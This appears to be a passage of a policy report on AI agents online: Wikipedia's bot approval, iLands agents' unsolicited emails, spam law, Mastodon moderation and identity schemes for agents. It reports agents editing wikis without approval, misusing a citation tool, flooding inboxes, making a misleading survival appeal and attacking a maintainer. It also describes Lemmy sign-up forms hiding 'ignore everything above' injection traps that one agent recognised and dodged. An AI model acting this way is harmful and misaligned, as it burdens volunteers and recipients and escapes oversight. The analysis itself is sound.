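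TomWikiAssist probably wasn't the main cause. Editors had been arguing about agents since mid-February, and in August 2025 they had given administrators the power to delete AI-written articles quickly. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lebleu told 404 Media the community had been divided on the issue, but that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were becoming worried.

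The guideline is about text, so it applies equally to a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. It also makes approval of an article-writing agent practically impossible, since the Bot Approvals Group can approve only tasks that the community supports. An operator could still apply to run an agent for another task, such as repairing dead links. In June 2026, Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales ruled out letting AI edit articles directly but said agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (AFP, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

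### Fixed tasks and open-ended ones

A trial is informative only if the bot's later edits resemble the ones in the trial. Suppose a bot that corrects the format of dates makes 50 trial edits without a mistake. If it normally got 6% of its edits wrong, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing this (0.94 to the power of 50 is about 0.045). The approvals group can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 6%, and 1,000 edits without a mistake would lower that bound to 0.3%. The bot does the same thing every time, so the estimate should hold for the next 10,000 edits.

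The same calculation means very little for an agent that chooses its own work. It might spend the trial summarising forecasting websites and the next week rewriting biographies of living people, where its mistakes could be different and more harmful. Its operator can also swap the model or give the agent a new character, so the agent that runs may no longer be the one the group approved. The policy expects operators to discuss large changes first, but other editors can't see a change made on somebody's home computer. They learned about the change to TomWikiAssist only because its code was public.

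An honest request from Jacobs would also have been hard to assess. "Add important things that are missing" describes what Wikipedia's human editors do without needing approval. They choose their own topics, and others correct them afterwards. This works partly because people are slow and get tired. Lebleu told Adair that an AI agent, by contrast, "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

In the February discussion, some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that the rule was designed to catch speed and volume, whereas an agent can work at a human pace. The policy defines a bot by whether a person makes the decisions, which seems to include agents. But editors can't observe who is making the decisions when an account makes ten careful edits a day.

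An operator could make an agent fit the approval system by restricting it to one narrow job and keeping the model fixed. The trial would then be a useful guide to how the agent would behave after approval, but the agent would have much less freedom to choose what to do.

### Permission and public edits

Wikipedia's software saves a bot's edits even if the bot hasn't been approved, whereas X blocks API posts from programs that lack permission. The bot TomWikiAssist published several Wikipedia articles without approval. Editors limited the damage because they could see each change in the page's history, list everything the account had done, and undo it. ISD's *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022) attributes the site's resistance to vandalism to this openness, along with quick reversal, locked pages, and patrols by bots and people.

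Requiring approval still helps, mainly by making it easier to block a bot. Lebleu only had to show that TomWikiAssist was a bot without approval, not that its articles were bad. Otherwise editors might have had to check its citations one at a time and argue over each with software that could keep replying indefinitely. Approval also makes it reasonable to hide a bot's edits from the editors on patrol. Reddit's [App] label marks an account as automated, while Wikipedia's flag also means that other editors have seen the bot work and accepted it.

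Requiring permission and making edits public offer little protection against an undeclared agent that writes plausibly. Undoing an edit takes seconds, but someone first has to work out whether it is wrong, and a page's history doesn't show whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. If an agent makes 100 sourced edits a day and each takes five minutes to check, volunteers need more than eight hours a day to check them all. In 2022, the ISD researchers asked how well Wikipedia would withstand subtler, longer-term manipulation. One editor in the 2026 discussion bet that any participant could build an agent that would edit undetected.

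In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement that almost all of these were tests, on pages that general readers don't see. Some of the edits were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites, according to Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*. The Foundation could publish a list of the edits because Wikipedia keeps a record of every change. But it found them through a special investigation, which it began only after reports that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved elsewhere.

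Reversing edits also does not reduce the load that agents put on the site by reading its pages. The same company's agents made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their agents easy for site owners to identify.

Making edits public protects a wiki only if enough people check them. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki that had little other activity, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Far more people check English Wikipedia's pages, but The Signpost (2026) noted in April that the number of active administrators had dropped again.

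## iLands, Mastodon and email: agents on open networks

Wikipedia's editors can list everything an account has done on the site and undo it. Nobody can do that with email, because it is an open network. Anyone can run a mail server and write to anyone else, and no company owns all of it. The social network Mastodon has a similar design. In August and September 2026, people who use or run these networks began to complain about AI agents. Many of the agents that sent email said plainly that they were AI, but recipients were still annoyed.

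### The iLands emails

iLands is an app in which people create AI agents that run on the company's own systems. Each agent has a character, a memory and a balance of tokens, an in-app currency that pays for the computing it uses. The founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote on X in September that 1,000 tokens cover roughly $1 of computing, that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000, and that the average agent spends about 230 a day. At that rate, an agent that earns nothing runs out after 13 to 43 days. It then enters "Deep Rest", which Tang described as recoverable. At the time, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in that state.

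Agents can top up their balance by finding paid work. Kgomo writes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that, according to the company's documentation, agents with the right permissions can have their own email addresses, research the public web and contact people.

In late August the founder of DB Pro, a database program, published emails from two agents, one of which was from iLands. The agents had picked out the founder's comment from more than a thousand in a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, read the product's website and found an email address. The iLands agent offered to research competitors, and the other offered marketing help.

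Emails from agents soon became far more frequent. Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received more than a dozen pitches in three days, mostly offering to do his research for around $25 (Tedium, *The Worst Spam Emails*, 2026). The first pitch corrected a poem on his website's error page. An agent calling itself Valdris asked a small games site to announce its five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure (Codega, *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, 2026). Other agents offered to describe footage from exposed surveillance cameras or, for a fee, to explain what an AI agent is (Koebler, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026).

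Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who studies whether AI could be conscious, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some contained only questions, but most requested a donation or paid work.

Tang apologised to Sebo on X and wrote, "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails." He said the company had added an unsubscribe option. It was also reviewing limits on how much agents could send, ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person, and controls for people who wanted no further contact, he said.

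Tang may well be right that nobody ordered the emails, but the agents didn't need orders. iLands had given thousands of them a shrinking balance, an email address and a reason to look for customers, so it isn't surprising that many chose people who write about AI for a living. In October the company celebrated the results on its home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*. The page featured an agent called Pip, whose "one careful email" to the philosopher Henry Shevlin had led to a paid commission, and another that had written to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and become the first verified earner of US dollars in the company's records.

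### iLands since September

iLands reported 77,508 active agents on 23 October, nearly three times Tang's September figure. It also reported that 5,210 agents had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X, whose rules forbid most unsolicited automated replies. These are the company's own figures. The home page doesn't include a count of emails, so it is hard to tell whether the new controls reduced the number sent.

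Many agents apparently still can't earn enough to cover their costs, so they remain under pressure to find customers. In September users posted a *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, complaining about systems that make it difficult for agents to remain active and asking for ways to take part without heavy spending.

Some of the selling has moved elsewhere, including to the programmers' site dev.to, where an agent called Favour published *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026). The article confirmed that the emails and Tang's apology were real, and ended by inviting readers to send in claims for checking. Favour said that the other agents had emailed strangers, whereas it wrote "where people came looking". That is a fair distinction for readers, but dev.to's moderators still have to deal with whatever the agents post.

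Journalists were still writing about the agents in December. In *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks*, a Dublin InQuirer article, Neylon (2026) describes iLands agents that also lectured her on ethics.

### Honest labels and full inboxes

On 8 September, Kgomo received an email from an agent called Christopher. Christopher criticised how Kgomo was positioning his publishing tool, offered to write a short memo on the subject, and described itself as "an AI to be straight with you". The email ended with a note that an AI agent on iLands had sent it. According to *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), the agents that emailed the news site Futurism often admitted in the subject line that they were AI.

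Emails like these meet most of the requirements a bot disclosure law could impose. They would satisfy California's BOT Act and the main requirement of the failed AB 410. But disclosure can't help much when the problem is the number of emails, because a recipient who knows that all 40 came from AI still has to deal with them.

The quality of the writing makes this worse. Kgomo notes that an irrelevant pitch takes no time to reject, whereas a plausible criticism of the recipient's work seems to deserve a moment's thought. Someone who gets many such emails doesn't have time to consider them all. A human freelancer has to spend time on each tailored pitch, which limits how many people get one, but an agent can research and write one for very little money.

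Agents can collectively send people too much email even if no single agent behaves badly. Suppose 77,508 agents each sent one email a week, and all chose from the same 5,000 people who write publicly about AI. Each person would receive about 15 emails a week, even if no agent wrote to the same person twice. Each agent's operator would see one polite email. Only the recipients, or a company that could see all the outgoing mail, would know there was a problem.

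An honestly labeled agent can still make a misleading appeal. An agent called Yun told Futurism that every action drained its token budget, making the search for work "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture seemed to show a preteen child. Tangermann thought this suggested that refusing to pay would get an AI child unplugged. The threat was less serious than it sounded, because Deep Rest is reversible.

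Labels make filtering easier. The emails to Tedium came from the domain iLands.app, so one rule in a mail program could have hidden them all. But easy filtering also gives senders a reason to stop labelling.

*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, a September post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes an email that complained about this from the other side. The sender claimed to be an agent that identified itself as one in everything it posted, and said it gained nothing by doing so because websites treated it exactly like bots that didn't. Schneier thought the email read like AI but accepted that a person might have been posing as an agent. The complaint is accurate about incentives, but a site that wants no automated accounts has no reason to admit those that identify themselves.

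### What US anti-spam law requires

The main US law on unwanted email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. It lets businesses email strangers without asking first. It covers any email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, and a single email can violate it.

A commercial email must have accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a notice that it is an advertisement or solicitation, a valid postal address, and clear instructions for opting out of further emails. The sender has ten business days to honour an opt-out.

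The iLands agents disclosed that AI wrote their emails, but CAN-SPAM doesn't require that, and an AI label doesn't meet its requirement to identify an email as an advertisement. Until mid-September the emails also had no unsubscribe link. A working reply address can serve instead, but only if the email clearly tells recipients they can use it to opt out. Christopher's pitch ended with "no is a complete answer", which probably doesn't meet that standard.

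Some of the emails to Sebo were probably outside the CAN-SPAM Act. An agent that offers research for $25 is advertising a service, but one that asks a question about consciousness isn't, and one that asks for a donation probably isn't either. Willison recounts that in December 2025 the programmer Rob Pike was furious to receive an unsolicited thank-you note from an agent in AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage. The note didn't advertise anything, so the Act would not have applied no matter how many people had received one.

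The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per email. State attorneys general and internet providers can also sue, but an ordinary recipient can't. The Act overrides most state laws on commercial email, but not those against falsehood and deception, so California could not simply require agents to get consent. In the EU, businesses generally need consent before sending marketing emails to an individual.

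Organisations that fight spam define it differently. Spamhaus, whose blocklists many mail providers use, counts any unsolicited bulk email as spam, whatever its content. M3AAWG, an industry group, focuses on deceptive methods that make bulk email look personal. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* concludes that unsolicited but honest emails from AI agents are textbook spam by Spamhaus's definition but a less certain case under M3AAWG's guidance.

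Spamhaus's approach fits the complaints better because it is based on consent and volume. But its test for bulk, according to emailexpert, is "substantially similar content at scale", which is difficult to apply to agents because a language model can write every email from scratch.

### Who sends an email that nobody ordered

CAN-SPAM places most of its duties on anyone who "initiates" a commercial email, which means originating or transmitting it, or intentionally inducing another person to do so. The duty to honour opt-outs falls mainly on the "sender", a person who initiates the email and whose product, service or website it promotes.

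The agent itself can't be the sender because, like Perplexity's shopping assistant, it isn't a person. That leaves the agent's operator and iLands.

Suppose Christopher's operator described a business analyst in the app, pressed a button and never heard about the email. The operator did not write it or choose who would get it. They also did not induce "another person" to send it, since the agent is software. A court could still treat the agent as the operator's tool, and would be much more likely to if the operator had told it to find customers by email.

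iLands is in a weaker position than an ordinary mail company. The Act exempts routine conveyance, such as a mail provider passing on its customers' messages, but only when another person has identified the recipients or supplied their addresses. Here an agent running on iLands' systems found the addresses. The company therefore probably initiated the emails, even if nobody there knew about them.

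It is less clear whether iLands is also the sender. The emails promoted research by particular agents, but they carried the company's name, and the earnings would have paid for its tokens.

The answer affects how many agents a single opt-out covers. If iLands is the sender, one opt-out should stop commercial email from all of its agents. If each operator is a separate sender, Sebo might have had to opt out about 40 times, and even then another agent could legally have written to him. The company's new link avoids this problem in practice because it lets people unsubscribe from all iLands emails at once, as Koebler confirmed.

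Tang's finding that no human directed the emails would be a weak defence under CAN-SPAM. The law's requirements to include an opt-out and a postal address don't depend on intent, unlike liability under California's BOT Act. The FTC can also seek an order to stop without proving what anyone knew. CAN-SPAM is therefore better suited to unattended agents than the BOT Act, even though it predates them by two decades. However, it doesn't limit how many truthful first emails different senders can send.

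### Mastodon's separate servers

Mastodon is free software for running a social network similar to X. Thousands of servers use it, each with its own administrator, members and rules, and they exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub. The non-profit that develops the software runs a few servers but has no authority over the rest.

An operator can mark an account as automated by ticking a box in its settings, which adds a badge to its profile. The software doesn't check whether an unmarked account is automated. Individual servers may make the badge compulsory, but when Radivojevic and colleagues ran an unlabelled test bot in 2024, it met no response.

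Administrators have more control over who joins. They can leave registration open, close it, or approve each new account by hand, usually after asking why the person wants to join. Approval worked well when writing a convincing answer took some effort. A language model can now write hundreds of them, and someone has to read them all, even if every application is rejected.

Szell (2026), who helps run the server datasci.social, reported on 30 August that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% in the preceding weeks, and he blamed AI bots. He gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from two attempts a day to about 22, which would be a nuisance for volunteers but hardly an attack. He also didn't explain how he knew that the applicants were bots.

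The server responded with a new rule, "Only human users". Szell added that the bots "won't care, but it's now explicit". The rule may still save moderators some work, much as Wikipedia's approval rule does for its editors.

There is no good reason to blame iLands for this rise. Szell didn't mention the company, and in October it reported activity by its agents on only one outside social network, X. Private agents or ordinary spammers using language models could equally be responsible.

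One server's percentage is weak evidence about Mastodon as a whole. The closest thing to a wider survey covers Lemmy, software for Reddit-like forums that uses the same protocol. It comes from a second email that Schneier published, also supposedly from an agent, and nobody seems to have checked its figures. Of 477 Lemmy servers that responded, 257 required an application, and eight of those had hidden a trap for language models in the form. The largest of the eight, lemmy.ml, included a line telling any bot reading the form to ignore everything above and answer 24+24. A person would ignore the line, but a model that followed it would write 48, revealing that the applicant was a bot. Another server hid its instruction in characters that don't appear on the screen. These traps take little effort to set up, but they catch only models that follow stray instructions, and the agent behind the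 survey evidently recognised them.

Administrators can also limit or suspend an entire server. Limiting it hides its posts from their members unless they choose to follow the accounts, while suspending it cuts off contact. This works well against a server full of agents, but blocking a large, respectable server to stop one agent would also cut off thousands of people. That server's administrators could remove the agent's account, but the person running the agent can apply to another server or set up a new one. Each administrator then has to discover the problem and decide how to respond, unless they share blocklists.

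### One company or many private machines

iLands can do what no Mastodon administrator can, which is to change the behaviour of nearly all the agents in question at once. Of its 77,508 active agents, people created 77,356 inside the app and brought only 152 from outside. The company could keep one list of everyone its agents have contacted and allow one unsolicited email per person per month. That rule would have reduced Sebo's 40 emails to one, without anyone having to judge what they said or identify a single operator.

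A mail company can impose a similar limit. AgentMail's *agent email* describes a service that lets an agent open its own inbox. The agent can write only to the person it names as its human until that person claims it, for example by giving it a one-time code. This helps establish that somebody is responsible for the agent, but it doesn't stop an operator from approving a thousand pitches.

An agent on a private machine may have no such company behind it. In late August, 404 Media received a long email from "Kudzu", which claimed to be an agent running on a laptop and put "(automated)" in the subject line. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kudzu's human had told it to earn money and had spent $147.17 on computing, but had made nothing. Kudzu's label was as honest as Christopher's, but Kudzu had no founder to apologise for it and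 no shared unsubscribe list. If a thousand people ran agents like it, a recipient would have to deal with each one separately.

Companies that receive email can still block some of it. The supposed agent that complained to Schneier about labels had set up its own mail server without paying for a domain name. It said that six of its first seven emails got through, including to Google, and that a smaller, stricter company rejected the other. Most mail providers rejected email from the server address of the agent behind the Lemmy survey, so it had to send its message through another service.

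An operator can avoid that difficulty by giving an agent an ordinary email account. Google imposes its strictest rules, including a requirement to offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing emails, on anyone who sends about 5,000 or more emails a day to Gmail users. If a thousand operators each ran an agent that sent 20 emails a day, they would together send 20,000, but none of them would come near the threshold.

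## Identity schemes for agents and for people

When a thousand agents send someone emails, the recipient usually can't tell whether a thousand people run them or just one. Engineers have proposed two remedies. One gives each agent an identity, so that a site can recognise it and perhaps trace its operator. The other gives people a way to prove they are human, so that a site can limit how much each person does, whether directly or through software.

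### Signed requests

Websites have long recognised bots by their user-agent string, which any program can copy, or by their network address, which cloud customers share and change. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a replacement based on digital signatures. The current specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

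Suppose an operator wants a film forum to recognise her agent. Her software generates a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The agent keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones. She publishes the public key in a file on a web domain she controls.

Each time the agent requests a page from the forum or submits a comment, it attaches three extra lines. One gives the web address of the public key, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third is the signature. The signature has to cover at least the forum's domain name, so the forum can't reuse it to pose as the agent on another site.

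The forum's server fetches the public key, keeps a copy, and checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired. If the check succeeds, the forum can log, limit or block the agent using the address where its key is published.

By default, the signature doesn't cover the text of a comment. Someone who intercepted a signed request could attach different text and send it to the same forum until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute. An operator can add a digital fingerprint of the text to the signature, which would make the signature much better evidence of who posted what.

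A valid signature shows only that somebody with a key from that address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. Operators can also abandon one address and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

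Cloudflare proposed the system in May 2025 and was accepting signatures by July, before the IETF had a working group for it. IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced the group that October, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some and calls its system experimental, according to Rijo. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation.

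These signatures mostly identify companies. If a million people use the same company's agent, a site sees one signer and may have to choose between tolerating an abusive user and blocking everybody. In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced a coalition to work on this. Cloudflare customers can already act against one abusive account through a "Hashed User ID", a code that distinguishes one user of a shared agent from the rest. But an agent on a home computer has no company to vouch for its user, and Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that the proposal mainly concerns agents that companies host and that Cloudflare treats local agents such as OpenClaw separately.

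### Tying an agent to its operator

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's number plate. Strangers can read the plate, but they need the registry to find the driver. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold an operator's name and release it only when needed, such as for legal action.

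One proposal is to give each running copy of an agent a unique identifier, called an agent ID. The ID can carry other information, such as certificates about the agent's tools or how closely a person supervises it. If an agent harassed people on three platforms, its ID could show that the incidents were connected. It could also link the agent to any sub-agents it had created.

A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it, and untrustworthy operators may be the most eager to get one. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 finding that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

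*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes how a person could formally authorise an agent using extensions to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons. Suppose someone wants an agent to buy train tickets for up to $200. She logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. She then signs a delegation token, a digital document that refers to both her identity and the agent's and sets the $200 limit and an expiry time. The agent presents the token to the ticket site, which verifies it with the provider. The site's operator can then tell that the buyer is an agent, whom it is acting for and what limits apply.

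This can also work for an agent on a home computer. But South and colleagues allow the identity to be as simple as an email account, which an operator can open under an invented name. If GitHub had required such a token from MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, the maintainer might have found only another pseudonymous account. To find the operator, he would have needed an identity provider that had checked a document or a payment card.

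Delegation is less settled than signing. Web Bot Auth does not cover it. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft specification, would build delegation on existing standards, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys research on keeping an agent within its limits when it passes work to other agents.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) suggests a way to trace agents without making them carry their operators' identities everywhere. A person or company affected by an agent would send incident details to the agent's vendor, which would look up the session responsible. The proposal cites a 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, but nobody knew OpenAI's agent was responsible until the two investigations connected. A tracing system would have helped because OpenAI had the records. It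 would help much less with an agent whose only records are on its operator's laptop.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove that they are real, while leaving agents unidentified. An issuer, such as a government, checks each person once, using a step that software can't complete alone, such as appearing in person. It then gives that person a digital credential, which they keep on a phone or other device.

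The system must ensure that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that nobody can link the person's accounts on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

These requirements seem to conflict, since a site has to recognise a returning person without learning who they are. A common solution is to store a secret number *s* on the person's device. When the person signs up to a site *d*, the device computes a pseudonym *p* = *H*(*s*, *d*), where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The device sends *p* with a zero-knowledge proof that *p* comes from a secret belonging to one of the issuer's valid credentials. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the site doesn't learn which credential it is.

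If the same person tries to open a second account on the film forum, the device produces the same *p* and the forum can refuse. On a shopping site, the device produces a different *p*, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same user.

This would make a ban much harder to evade, which the platforms' ordinary account checks can't do. A site that bans *p* stops the person from opening another account with that credential, without learning their name. On Moltbook, about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million registered agents. With one agent per credential, they could have registered about 17,000 at most.

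### World ID

The best-known working system is World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system uses them to check privately that the person hasn't enrolled before. The person can then use their World ID to prove to other services that they are a distinct human. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites World's own count of about 18 million people enrolled.

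Only about 0.2% of the world's population has looked into an Orb to verify a World ID. Even if all of them had used Reddit daily, they would have made up at most 15% of its daily users at the end of 2025. So Reddit could offer World ID as one way to pass its human check, but could hardly require it.

Axios reported in April 2026 that World had struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up (*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*). World was making its protocol open source so that any app could use it, and launching a separate World ID app. In July, its foundation raised $52 million to expand the system across services including Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October, World launched tools for banks, including a way to verify AI agents (Singal, 2026,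 *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

World also lets verified people vouch for agents. Its AgentKit toolkit lets a person delegate their World ID to what the company calls a "human-backed agent" (The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). World first released the toolkit as a beta for developers and later opened it to individuals. Supported agents include OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes. The person connects their proof through a web interface, generates an API key and links the agent (Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*).

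With AgentKit, a site learns that a unique person is behind the agent but not who that person is, which is almost the reverse of what a delegation token provides.

| Scheme | What a site learns | Who could name the operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Requests came from the holder of a published key | Perhaps the company that hosts the key's address | IETF draft, already in use by large companies |
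| Delegation token | Which agent is acting, for which account, within what limits | The identity provider, if it checked | Research and early drafts |
| Personhood credential | A distinct person holds the account | Nobody, by design | World ID in use; other designs proposed |
| AgentKit | A distinct person has vouched for the agent | Nobody, by design | Available to individuals with a World ID |

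To enforce laws such as California's BOT Act, a prosecutor needs the name of the person to bring a case against. A personhood credential is designed to withhold its holder's name. Such a credential would have let GitHub permanently exclude MJ Rathbun's operator, but it wouldn't have helped the maintainer sue the operator.

### Operators who don't sign

Signing requests is voluntary, and an operator who wants an agent to pass as human has a reason not to do it. Companies may also decline, as Perplexity did with Amazon, if they expect a site to block agents that identify themselves.

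People's browsers don't sign requests, so a site can't treat unsigned traffic worse without penalizing people too. If the film forum limited every unsigned visitor to one comment a day, it would restrict nearly all of its human members. Meunier and Major warn that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a bot, a person or somebody hiding something.

The usual compromise is to demand a signature only from visitors that behave like bots. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) describes how a site can look for signs such as a high volume of requests or very short gaps between them, and restrict visitors that show these signs unless they identify themselves acceptably. This is reasonable for crawlers that download a whole site, but it still relies on guessing from behaviour, and careful operators are good at making their bots look ordinary. It wouldn't have caught the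 University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit, because the surviving ones posted only about once a day.

The alternative is to require a credential from everyone. Porcelli proposes that participating sites admit only declared bots of their choosing and people who can prove they are human. The proof would come from the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer their residents. A person would show their wallet once to an issuer, which would give them a limited supply of anonymous tokens, and their browser would use one at each site. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't later recognise where anyone used them.

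This closes the gap, but it requires people to show a token to read a web page. Porcelli intends it for only part of the web, and it can't run without suitable wallets and a registered issuer. Larger companies are interested in the same general idea. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *Keeping the internet authentic*, that Cloudflare and browser makers are developing a protocol to verify legitimate access by both people and agents.

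Sites can also reward agents that sign. Chan and colleagues suggest separate "agent channels", with simpler interfaces and higher limits than the pages people use. An agent that books trains might well sign to get faster access to the booking system, but an agent posing as a person has nothing to gain from a channel for agents.

### Lent, rented and stolen credentials

Personhood credentials have a different weakness: the person who passed the check may not be the one who uses the account. People have long been paid to pass online checks for others. Porcelli notes that by 2010 there was a market for human CAPTCHA solvers, with prices as low as a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs. Idena, an earlier personhood system, verified people by having them take tests at the same time, and some of them rented out their keys.

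Limiting each person to one credential makes it more expensive to run many accounts. For example, an operator who wants 50 accounts on a forum that allows one per credential would have to rent 49 credentials from other people. At a hypothetical $10 a month each, that would cost $490 a month. A hobbyist probably wouldn't pay that, but a company selling fake reviews might.

People who rent out their credentials also risk a permanent ban from the forum, but that will deter only those who care about using it. Giving each person a separate, unlinkable pseudonym on each site protects privacy, but it also makes renting safer, because a ban on one site doesn't affect the person's accounts elsewhere.

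World's partial answer is to check the user's face again later. *BioBind* (2026) explains that one version, Face Auth, compares faces on the user's own phone. A draft design would instead compare them in a sealed-off part of a cloud computer, which would see the raw images and sign the result. Either check makes it harder to use a stolen phone or a credential somebody has sold outright, but neither stops a person from accepting $10 a month to pass the face checks for someone else.

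Face checks also fit awkwardly with AgentKit, because a human-backed agent is meant to be able to work while its owner is asleep. Someone who stole the agent's API key could presumably also use its human-backed status until the owner or the service revoked the key. This is a realistic risk, since Moltbook exposed about 1.5 million agents' keys in a single breach.

Even an honest owner can use a valid credential to hold an account and let an agent write everything on it. Porcelli writes that his scheme "bounds identities and says nothing about content", and he deliberately allows people to run programs within their own quota. The agent that argues about films could therefore have a verified human behind it and still lie about who is talking, but its operator could run only one such account on a forum instead of fifty.

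### Privacy

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that binding agents to people could expose operators to harassment and discourage whistleblowing. They answer that the identity can stay confidential and that not every use of an agent needs one. Another risk is that the identity provider in South and colleagues' scheme could see which services each person's agent visits. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that a site can check without contacting the provider, though both add complexity.

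Web Bot Auth has a privacy problem that applies mainly to individuals. The key for a news company's crawler reveals little about anyone, but a key for one person's only agent lets every site the agent visits recognise that person's activity, and sites could combine their records. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a specific human, which is sensible but hard for a hobbyist with one agent to follow, because the agent's key in effect identifies her. She could use a different key and address for each site, but she would lose the reputation that signing was supposed to build. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes letting sites admit and limit bots without tying a request to a particular sender.

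An obvious objection to World ID is that it scans people's eyes, and they can't replace their irises as they would a leaked password. Adler and colleagues, who defend such credentials in general, reply that a credential needn't involve biometrics and could instead rest on something like a tax number. They also argue that without such credentials, institutions under pressure from bots may demand full identity documents, which would be worse for privacy. This argument is fair, since Reddit already lists government ID as its last resort. Even with the cryptography, however, sites can link a person's visits by network address unless the person also uses an anonymity service such as Tor.

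### Exclusion and concentrated power

Any compulsory credential shuts out people who can't get one. They may live far from an Orb, lack a suitable phone or have no official documents. Adler and colleagues list fair access among the problems a system must manage, and recommend several issuers so that people can choose how to prove they are human.

Permanent bans would also make mistakes more serious. Meta wrongly closed the accounts of people who had spent years building them, but those people could at least try to start again. Someone whose only personhood credential was wrongly banned from a site couldn't open another account there. A credential system could issue new pseudonyms every year so that bans expired, but then operators who had been rightly banned could also return.

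Operators of small agents can also be excluded. Anyone can publish a key under Web Bot Auth, and any site can check it without a prior arrangement, but many sites rely on Cloudflare to decide which signers to trust. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that operators have to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policies and generate enough traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive agents. A home agent that leaves ten comments a day would presumably generate too little traffic to qualify, however well it behaved.

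Cloudflare has a reasonable case for being selective about bots. In October it began checking continuously whether bots it had verified were respecting sites' stated preferences and slowing down when told to, on the grounds that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour (Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026)). It has also argued that sites should care less about who is human, because "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans" (Cloudflare). But somebody has to decide which bots are wanted, and a company that decides for much of the web has a lot of power over new competitors and hobbyists.

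Personhood credentials concentrate power in the issuer, whether that is World or a government, because an issuer that refuses somebody could keep them off every site that requires its credential. Adler and colleagues again propose having several issuers, but this weakens the limit on accounts per person. A forum that accepts credentials from five unconnected issuers can't tell when the same person has enrolled with all of them, so one operator could hold five accounts there without renting any credentials.

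## Open-weight models and the cost of running an agent

If an operator runs five forum accounts using a model on a company's servers, that company can see every request and stop serving the operator, even if the forum never notices a problem. An operator who downloads an open-weight model avoids this control and usually pays less for each comment, but still has to spend money or effort on the accounts and on getting people to read their posts.

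### What a provider's terms can do

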